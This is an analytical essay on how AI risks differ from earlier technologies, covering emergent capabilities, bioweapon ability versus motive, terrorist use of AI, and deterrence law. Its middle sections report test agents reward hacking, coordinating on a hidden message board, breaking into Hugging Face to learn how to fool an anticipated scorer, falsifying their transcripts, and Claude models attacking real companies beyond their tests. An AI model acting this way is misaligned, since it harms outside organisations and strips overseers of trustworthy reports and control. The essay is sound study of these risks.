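AI differs from the internet in how little work it takes to get from a better model to a new harmful use, not in being general. The internet precedent stops being reassuring if new dangers appear faster than societies can deal with the old ones. The thresholds and the persuasion experiments show several dangers growing at about the same time, but not how often AI will produce new ones.

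### Derek Thompson and emergent capabilities

The writer Derek Thompson thinks AI is abnormal for another reason. In an essay replying to him, Kapoor and Narayanan say he accepts their view that AI will affect jobs slowly but not their view of its risks. He argues that every general-purpose technology creates risks that are hard to predict from past patterns, and that AI is worse because its capabilities are *emergent*, meaning that they appear without anyone planning them and even the developers may not know about them. Thompson thinks this justifies "extraordinary" regulation, in which the government stops companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

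Kapoor and Narayanan mostly dispute the regulation and say little about emergence. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it relies on predicted harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also want its supporters to say how far they would go, including whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit the movement of AI researchers between countries.

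Their best precedent for a sudden jump in capability comes from software security. For years, automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks, have been far better than people at finding flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders used them well because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. A better fuzzer, however, affected only software, so security engineers could give it their full attention, and nobody had to check whether it had also become good at biology or political argument.

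Emergence causes a problem for resilience that the essay doesn't address. Nobody can prepare a specific defence against a danger that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that screening DNA orders helps whether or not an attacker used AI, but someone first had to realise that DNA orders were a weak point. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testing may not reveal a dangerous capability before release.

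Thompson's solution has much the same problem, because a government that wants to block dangerous products has to decide which dangers to test for. When OpenAI described its own framework in August 2026, it mentioned biological, chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, but not persuasion. Measures that don't depend on a list, such as releasing a model to a few users first and watching what they do with it, work better against unexpected dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan might accept some of these measures, since they regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention and think that, if companies do it well, it could give defenders more time to prepare.

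## How few people were both able and willing to cause mass harm

Some people have always wanted to kill, and one person can do it with a car, a gun or a stick of dynamite, but hardly anyone could kill hundreds of thousands. Nuclear and biological weapons required scarce materials, rare skills or a large organisation, and the people who had those things seldom wanted to kill strangers at random. This gave societies protection that nobody had planned. Bill Joy feared losing that protection when he warned about "extreme individuals" in 2000.

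### Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make, requiring only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he couldn't have known that a bomb would need scarce plutonium or enriched uranium.

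In this story, Szilard can't keep his discovery secret, because he has to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, and that spreads the idea. If the government closes physics departments, the dismissed students will wonder what it is hiding, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will make the same discovery independently. After a few cities are destroyed, governments might have enough support to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some and officials would overlook others.

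The argument depends on a group that Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He assumes that a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, whether out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. Among billions of people, there would still be many such people. They do limited damage as long as almost none of them has the means. Bostrom expects more people to want to destroy a city after the first attack, because everyone would then have the idea in mind.

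A society can survive more such people if each can do less damage. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably escape, although a rich terrorist group would become more dangerous. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team has to succeed.

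### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies this argument to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. His position gives him better information than most people have, but also a commercial interest in how governments respond.

Amodei thinks people with the skill to cause mass death may be less likely than others to want to. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. But Amodei thinks such people are rare, and that even they lacked the ability to make or obtain a contagious weapon.

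Amodei fears that AI will "break the correlation between ability and motive". A model might give a virologist's help to a disturbed loner who could never have finished a biology degree. Amodei worries less about models reciting facts than about a model coaching an ordinary person for weeks and working out what went wrong after each failure, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

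Amodei also thinks the best objection to his argument is that the people who gain this ability may not use it. A disease might infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular victims. It also doesn't suit the military fantasies many violent people have, and most of them may lack the patience for months of work. Amodei admits that this might be enough to save us, but calls it "very flimsy protection". Motives change, and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers can be very patient. He would bet against an attack as soon as it becomes widely possible, but thinks the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and a few years.

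### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had this motive as well as money and expertise. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the cult had many scientists and engineers. Bostrom describes it as well resourced and thinks it would probably have used the nuclear and biological weapons it was trying to get. But when its members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, they killed 14 people, fewer than some lone gunmen have killed, and injured hundreds.

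Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious ability to use them.

Aum's experience suggests that these weapons were hard to make, but it is weaker evidence that skill and malice rarely come together, because a cult doesn't need one person to have both. Its leader can recruit scientists and either persuade them to help or hide the purpose of their work. Recruiting is slow, though, and each new member might go to the police. A capable AI model would let a small group do without some of those recruits.

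Whether AI would have helped Aum depends on why the group failed. If its scientists couldn't work out what was going wrong in the laboratory, a good model might have got them further. It would have made less difference if they were short of suitable materials or badly managed.

### How the numbers multiply

A rough calculation shows why both sides can accept that mass murderers are rare and still disagree about AI. Suppose there are 5 billion adults, of whom one in a million is willing to cause mass death and one in 100,000 is able to. That makes 5,000 willing people and 50,000 able ones. If the two traits are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.05, so there is about a one in twenty chance that any such person exists.

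Now suppose AI makes one adult in 100 able, without making anyone more willing. The expected number of people who are both able and willing rises to 50. But if "able" means only knowing what to do, those people still need materials and hands-on skill. If these obstacles stop 49 out of 50, the expected number falls to one, with a 37 per cent chance that nobody remains.

If ability and willingness to cause mass harm are negatively correlated, fewer people have both before AI. Suppose willing people are only a tenth as likely as others to be able, because they tend to lack the discipline that long training requires. The expected number of people who are both able and willing before AI is then 0.005. How AI changes that number depends on whether it removes that disadvantage.

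| Relation between the traits | Before AI | After AI | After AI, if materials and hands-on skill stop 49 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05 | 50 | 1 |
| Willing people a tenth as likely to be able, before and after AI | 0.005 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Willing people a tenth as likely to be able before AI, equally likely after it | 0.005 | 50 | 1 |

Amodei expects something like the last row, where the number rises ten-thousandfold before accounting for physical obstacles. His best objection corresponds to the middle row, since someone too impatient to study biology may also be too impatient to follow a model's instructions for months.

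All of these inputs are invented, and nobody has good measurements of any of them. The table also leaves out groups like Aum and how often a willing and able person would attack. Still, it shows how much depends on the physical obstacles. Governments can strengthen those without changing any AI model, for example by requiring screening of DNA orders.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025 the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Working alone, they attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known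 genetic sequence. The researchers gave them the goal of each task and left them to work out the method.

The researchers assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

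The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

AI seemed to help in smaller ways. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. This estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

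The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. Models often made mistakes in a task that involved analysing DNA sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

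The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the main measure.

The tasks were also easier than a real attempt would be. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. Even so, about 19 in 20 people with AI failed to complete the core tasks, so an obstacle that stops 49 in 50 is plausible. But five people without AI succeeded after eight weeks of part-time work, so hands-on skill alone may be a weaker barrier than people assume. Some of the protection must come from how hard it is to get a laboratory and materials without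 attracting attention.

Amodei writes that, according to Anthropic's measurements, models in mid-2025 may already have doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's results are consistent with a doubling but make a tripling unlikely, at least for beginners doing tasks like these. Both figures are far below the thousandfold increase in ability in the calculation above.

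The trial didn't measure how much later models help. Participants had access to GPT-5, which OpenAI released during the trial, only for the last two weeks, and all the models in the trial are now out of date. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may have become better at using them. Tools that automate laboratory work could reduce the need for manual skill. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. A similar trial with 2026 models would be much more informative than further debate about this one.

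### What terrorists do with new technology

Most terrorists are cautious about new technology. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS. These weapons are cheap and reliable. A new kind of bomb that fails to explode wastes money and embarrasses the group, and testing it gives the police more chances to detect the group.

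Terrorists use AI mostly for propaganda. According to CSIS, the Afghan branch of Islamic State has used AI-generated newsreaders and reportedly trained its propagandists in AI. There is also some evidence that AI has helped with attacks. Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making explosive devices. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent but not to cause a dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks, because people under stress still make mistakes and a chatbot can't replace an experienced organisation.

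Cyberterrorism is an encouraging precedent because it suggests that a dangerous capability can exist for years without the people most feared using it. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes. As of May 2026, nobody had confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, although criminals and governments had carried out many.

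Typical terrorists are a poor guide to the apocalyptic residual. Most terrorist groups want political change and have supporters whom they would rather not kill, so an uncontrolled epidemic would be bad for them too. CSIS sees a greater danger in cults and in people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society in general and want it to collapse. Too few of these people have carried out past attacks to show what they would do with better weapons.

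AI may also make more people willing to cause mass harm. In 2021, police arrested a man with a crossbow at Windsor Castle. He planned to kill Queen Elizabeth and had discussed the plan with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. In Mother Jones (2026), several specialists in assessing violent threats warn that chatbots can speed up violent thinking as well as planning. One explanation quoted in the article is that getting technical information from a chatbot gives people planning violence "a feeling of power". If so, ability and motive could become positively correlated, because the conversations that teach someone how to attack would also encourage them to do it. CSIS is more cautious about cause and effect, since most isolated people never become terrorists and extremist material rarely produces violence by itself.

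### The people Anthropic caught

Evidence from real use looks different in hacking and biology. In hacking, ability has clearly spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an activist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state spy who each attacked multiple victims with Claude's help. Anthropic thinks these campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users no longer differed from the rest in technical skill, but in how well they orchestrated their operations. These hackers mostly wanted money, secrets or political effect, so their success is weak evidence of how many people want to cause mass death.

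The working scientists in the five biology cases are almost the reverse of the disturbed loner in Amodei's essay. They already had much of the ability to cause mass harm, but their motives are uncertain. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

Even experts who saw the evidence interpreted it differently. Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying the company doesn't know whether the most worrying project was meant to produce a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes further than the published evidence, which shows research with both peaceful and military uses, some of it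 state-supported.

How much Claude helped also varied. In one case, safeguards on the stronger models limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest ones, which the company judged to have provided mostly clerical help. In another, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable. It can report only on people it caught using its own models, so its records would not include someone who used only an open-weight model.

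A weapons group in northern Yemen more closely resembles Aum, an organised group that lacked a skill it needed. Its members already knew about rocket hardware, and they used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. Anthropic blocked many of their requests but not all. They test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. Anthropic later banned their accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

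## Technology that pursues aims its users did not choose

The hackers and rocket builders whom Anthropic caught used Claude to pursue their own aims. Dynamite, cars and guns also have dangerous users, but these technologies have no aims of their own. If advanced AI pursues aims its users did not choose, some of the ways societies adapted to older technologies will work less well.

### Brakes, worms and rabbits

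Machines have always failed their users. When a car's brakes fail, engineers look for the faulty part and design a better one. The search may take years, but the brakes do nothing to evade the repair in the meantime.

A technology can also spread beyond its maker's control. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself between computers running Unix. It got in through flaws in common network programs and by guessing weak passwords. It checked whether each machine already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he made it ignore that answer one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. By a rough estimate at the time, the worm infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the internet. Programmers at several universities analyzed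 it and sent out fixes within days.

Morris devised the one-in-seven rule in advance to defeat a countermeasure, and the worm couldn't revise it. When programmers closed the flaws that the worm used, its copies didn't search for new ones.

Living things can respond to countermeasures, though without planning. In 1859 a landowner in Victoria, Australia, released about two dozen rabbits, and their descendants overran much of the continent. In 1950 the government released the myxoma virus, which at first killed almost every rabbit that caught it. The survivors bred, milder strains of the virus spread, and within a few years far fewer infected rabbits died. But resistance took generations to build, and Australia had time to find a second virus.

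An *AI agent* is a system that plans and takes a series of actions through software tools with little or no human direction. An agent whose aim differs from the one its developer or user intended could be harder to deal with than a worm or a rabbit. If someone blocks its first route, it may work out what is in the way and try another within minutes. Closing a software flaw stops every copy of a worm that depends on it, but only delays an agent that can look for another.

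### How training can produce an unintended aim

An agent acquires its aims through training rather than from developers writing them line by line. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts many tasks and a grader, usually automated, scores each attempt. Software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The developer wants good solutions, but the grader rewards anything that looks like a good solution to it. *Reward hacking* means getting the score without doing the task as intended. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned more points than human players usually got.

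OpenAI's technical report on the events of July 2026 gives more recent examples. OpenAI had asked one agent to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. The agent got into where the original was stored and copied it, and training rewarded it for a correct answer. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a website that offered no way to set the time. It took control of the machine and changed the time stamp directly, and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that later did most of the damage.

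Training keeps whatever succeeds, even if nobody intended the result, a little like the myxoma virus did with the rabbits. The surviving rabbits passed on resistance to one disease, but a model rewarded for getting around obstacles may become better at getting around obstacles in general, including some that never came up in training.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. The test gives an agent a target program and one specified flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a piece of hidden data called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. In OpenAI's own testing, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

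OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the records.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared service that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the service, but agents launched the next evening were exchanging messages again within a day. The idea may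 not have been new to them, because the main model had trained while earlier agents were using such boards.

The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and found login details belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. On 11 July one agent took confidential files from Hugging Face's systems, and others quickly joined in. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that were already active on the board. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator control of one group of computers before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

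METR could see from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem, that many recognised the attack was outside their task. One agent reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to join. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

### What the agents were looking for

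The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report also describes them as cheating by looking for solutions online.

But METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated check that OpenAI wasn't running. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would review their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Because there was no such check, they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

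METR's evidence for the motive includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, sort the transcripts. METR lacked the time to check the results closely and can't rule out that Sol lied.

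The agents' attempts to fake evidence also support METR's account, because fake evidence would have been of little use to an agent that aimed only to get answers. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's records showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent managed to falsify small parts, apparently as tests. Morris had to anticipate the administrators' tricks himself when he designed his worm, but these agents anticipated a check without human help and worked for days on ways round it.

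The agents' deception was also limited. They mostly tried to fool automated graders and security checks, and METR found only rare and weak signs of attempts to hide from people. They did not try to disguise their chains of thought. When one agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

Some agents wrecked their own runs in experiments whose results could help only other agents, which a simple drive to score well doesn't explain. OpenAI thinks the habit of working together spread from training in which models used an official collaboration tool. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour, so the only account of this is OpenAI's own.

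### Other unauthorised actions in tests

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

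In the most serious case, a fictional company shared its name with a real one. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued the attack after concluding that the company was probably real. In two of the runs, it wrongly reasoned that the testers must have included the company on purpose.

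In another case Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It needed an email account to publish the package, but the first email providers it tried required a phone number. It tried a free number, then several ways of paying for one, and finally found a provider that didn't require one. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into one company's application but stopped once it concluded that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise.

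*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the breaches closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment. That seems fair for most of the runs, because the models were doing what the test asked in an environment they thought was simulated. Opus 4.7's decision to continue is harder to excuse. Mythos 5's search for an email account also shows that a model can be very persistent in getting around obstacles even when pursuing the aim its testers gave it.

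The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem the same month. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In one sequence, it tried to get the real maintainer of a piece of software to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI still called the attempt the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

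One run in 12 is a far higher rate than Anthropic's, but the two figures aren't comparable. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models open internet access and disables some of their safety filters to find out the most they can do. AISI also hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary. Anthropic's test environments lacked what the company described as standard safeguards, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

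OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking, and it ran the agents without its products' standing instructions and without a second model to review risky actions. In its later experiments, the products' instructions and software made agents at least 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. With seven attackers instead of 700, the attack would have been much smaller, but it might still have happened, because individual agents made the main discoveries and then shared them.

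### Learned tactics and a will of their own

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. It says they cheated because training had rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI had also given them impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a badly secured environment. The essay also calls misalignment an incoherent idea, because people use the word for both a model that obeys a request to make a bioweapon and one that disobeys an instruction not to hack.

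OpenAI's own investigation largely supports this account of the causes. But a defence can fail even against something that has no will. A chess program doesn't want anything in the ordinary sense, yet a player who blocks one of its attacks should expect another. Someone guarding a computer network needs to know whether an attacker will change its approach when blocked. The agents changed their approach at Hugging Face, whatever was happening inside them. That behaviour is enough to undermine any adaptation that relies on a hazard staying the same after people respond to it.

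The charge of incoherence has a simpler answer. A model that helps someone make a bioweapon because he asked is being misused, since the user intended the harm. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and user, and it told the agents to use one specified flaw. They did something else, which is clear without a theory of what humanity as a whole wants. The objection is stronger when a developer and a user want different things.

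The right response depends heavily on where the behaviour comes from. If the agents had learned a few bad tactics, OpenAI can remove the tasks that taught them and punish the tactics in training. If they had learned to do whatever a grader seems to reward, new tactics will replace the old ones. The evidence is mixed. Breaking into a company to study an imaginary scorer looks like more than a memorised trick, but the vetoed email and the model that stopped suggest that training can also instil limits. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them, which is the right way to settle this.

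The essay's best point is that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models running with reasonable safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, but its safeguards were off. But the safeguards a company runs around its model protect people only while the company controls how others use it, and anyone can run an open-weight model without them.

### Animals, employees and corporations

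People have long worked with creatures and organisations that have their own aims. Trainers at a marine centre in Mississippi once gave dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they brought in. One dolphin, Kelly, hid paper under a rock and tore off a small piece whenever she wanted a fish. Dolphins are still safe enough to keep, because their cunning is limited and the same pool will hold them from year to year. Breeders also had thousands of years to make dogs and horses easier to live with. AI agents, by contrast, become more capable every few months, and some can read the paper that describes how their trainers will check on them.

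Employees can read the rules too, and employers have learned to manage them with audits, supervision and a second signature on large payments. These measures can fail in a way that resembles the events at OpenAI. In 2016 American regulators found that staff at the bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet demanding sales targets, had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. But some employees had reported this, whereas no agent in METR's records told a human. A second signature also works because two people are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same time. Two copies of one model may well be, so an independent check requires a person or a very different model. METR had the same difficulty when it relied on Sol to analyse an attack in which Sol had taken part.

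Corporations are the best precedent for a technology that studies the rules and plans around them. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. AI companies and regulators can similarly monitor agents in everyday use as well as in tests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Those organisations would also need to monitor the system in everyday use, because if it can tell which tasks are trials, it could pass them all and behave differently afterwards.

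The comparison with Volkswagen does not extend to human involvement or speed. Volkswagen needed engineers to write the software and managers to approve it, and any of them could have refused or gone to the authorities. The plan also took years to carry out. The agents at OpenAI needed no human accomplices, and they went from their first message on the main board to an attack on another company in less than three days.

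## Punishment and deterrence when no person ordered the act

Bombers, gunmen and drunk drivers all risked arrest and prison. That risk discouraged some people from doing harm at all (*deterrence*), and prison kept others from doing it again (*incapacitation*). Theodore Kaczynski sent no more bombs after the FBI arrested him in 1996. Both effects depended on working out who was responsible (*attribution*).

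The economist Gary Becker gave the standard condition for deterrence in 1968. Someone who weighs the consequences will not commit a crime if the probability of punishment, multiplied by its severity, exceeds the gain. A thief who stands to gain $10,000 and has a one in ten chance of a $50,000 fine expects to lose only $5,000, so the theft is worthwhile. If the police catch one thief in four, he expects to lose $12,500, which is more than he would gain.

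People don't respond to punishment as this formula predicts. It implies that a government could catch half as many thieves, double the fine and lose no deterrence. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. When British police began breath-testing drivers in 1967, the sociologist H. Laurence Ross found, road casualties fell sharply and then crept back up as drivers learned how rarely anyone was tested, even though the penalty hadn't changed.

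Societies can also discourage a crime by making it harder. Bernardi and colleagues take from military strategy the distinction between *deterrence by denial* and *deterrence by punishment*. A better safe deters bank robbers by denial, and prison deters them by punishment. Punishment deters only someone who knows about the threat, cares about it and can act differently because of it, while the safe works against anything that tries to get in, whatever it wants or fears.

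### What Robert Morris intended

Robert Tappan Morris released his worm in 1988 from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell, but newspapers named him within days. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The section he was convicted under covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes losses of $1,000 or more.

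Morris hadn't meant to crash anything. When he saw how fast the worm was spreading, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. On appeal, he argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause the losses as well as to gain access.

In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Morris could be convicted for intending to access the computers, even if he did not intend the damage his worm caused. The court relied on a change in the law's wording. The 1984 version had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but in 1986 Congress put "intentionally" before the access only. Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, since he was authorised to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court rejected this because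 he had used flaws in network programs to enter other machines, and his worm guessed passwords on computers where he had no account. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Dealing with the worm cost more than $53,000 at the worst-hit site.

The ruling helps prosecutors when someone deliberately sends a program into other people's computers and it does more damage than he expected. It helps much less when nobody meant the program to enter those computers. The judges relied partly on a Senate report explaining that Congress wanted to punish intentional intrusions but not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" ones. That distinction counted against Morris, but it would probably protect a company whose agents escaped from a test by accident.

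### Why the 2026 break-ins are hard to prosecute

Nobody at OpenAI launched the break-in at Hugging Face the way Morris released his worm. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the law professor Paul Ohm, who told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment with a confession in it if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". American companies can be criminally liable for what employees do in the course of their work and partly for the company's benefit. But an AI agent isn't an employee, and prosecutors can't assume that a court would treat what the agent worked out as the company's knowledge.

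Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he wouldn't consider a charge for these hacks under current law.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, thinks this defence gets weaker with each incident. The first company whose agents broke out could say it didn't know they were capable of it, but after several incidents no company can. But a company may know that a break-in will happen without knowing which test will cause it. At the rate Anthropic found in its own tests, a company planning 235,000 runs should expect about ten break-ins, though any given run would almost certainly be harmless. The courts haven't decided whether that amounts to knowledge or only to carelessness.

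Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* suggests another option, a section of the same law that covers reckless damage. A company might be liable under it if it deliberately disabled its models' safeguards and left the models connected to outside networks. But the section still requires intentional access, even if the damage is only reckless, so prosecutors would face the same problem as before.

Even if prosecutors won, there might be nobody to imprison. Courts can fine a company but can't jail it, and to jail a manager or engineer, prosecutors would normally have to prove that person was guilty. OpenAI can switch off or retrain a model, which prevents it from doing further harm as long as nobody else has a copy. That protects the public from one model but gives other companies little reason to be careful.

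Attribution was also unreliable. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers several days later. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed until Anthropic searched its records. The public knows who was responsible in these cases largely because the companies looked and then admitted it. Harsher penalties could therefore give companies a reason not to look. If Nagin is right that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of punishment, this could weaken deterrence overall. Laws that require companies to report incidents could reduce the problem.

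### Liability without a guilty mind

Much of the law doesn't depend on intentions. A driver who hits a pedestrian through inattention has to pay for the injury, whether or not he committed a crime. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose treating AI similarly. They argue that AI programs don't have intentions as people do, at least for now, so rules that depend on intention could let companies escape liability by using AI.

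They suggest that courts could presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They also suggest holding the people who design, maintain and use an AI program liable for failing to take reasonable care, even where a human defendant would be liable only if he acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose. Nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI program instead of a human agent.

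Ayres and Balkin have a good answer to the objection that liability without proof of intent is unfair. The law often requires proof of what a person was thinking because a stricter rule would frighten innocent people out of doing or saying useful things. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened. But the people who build it do have liberty, and a company unsure what counts as reasonable care might abandon useful work as well as dangerous work.

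Under *negligence*, the standard Ayres and Balkin rely on most, the victim has to show that the company took too little care. This is hard to show for a new technology, because a court has to decide how much care was reasonable before anyone has much experience with it. Under *strict liability*, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. The court then doesn't have to judge the company's precautions, but it still has to decide whether the company's agent caused the harm.

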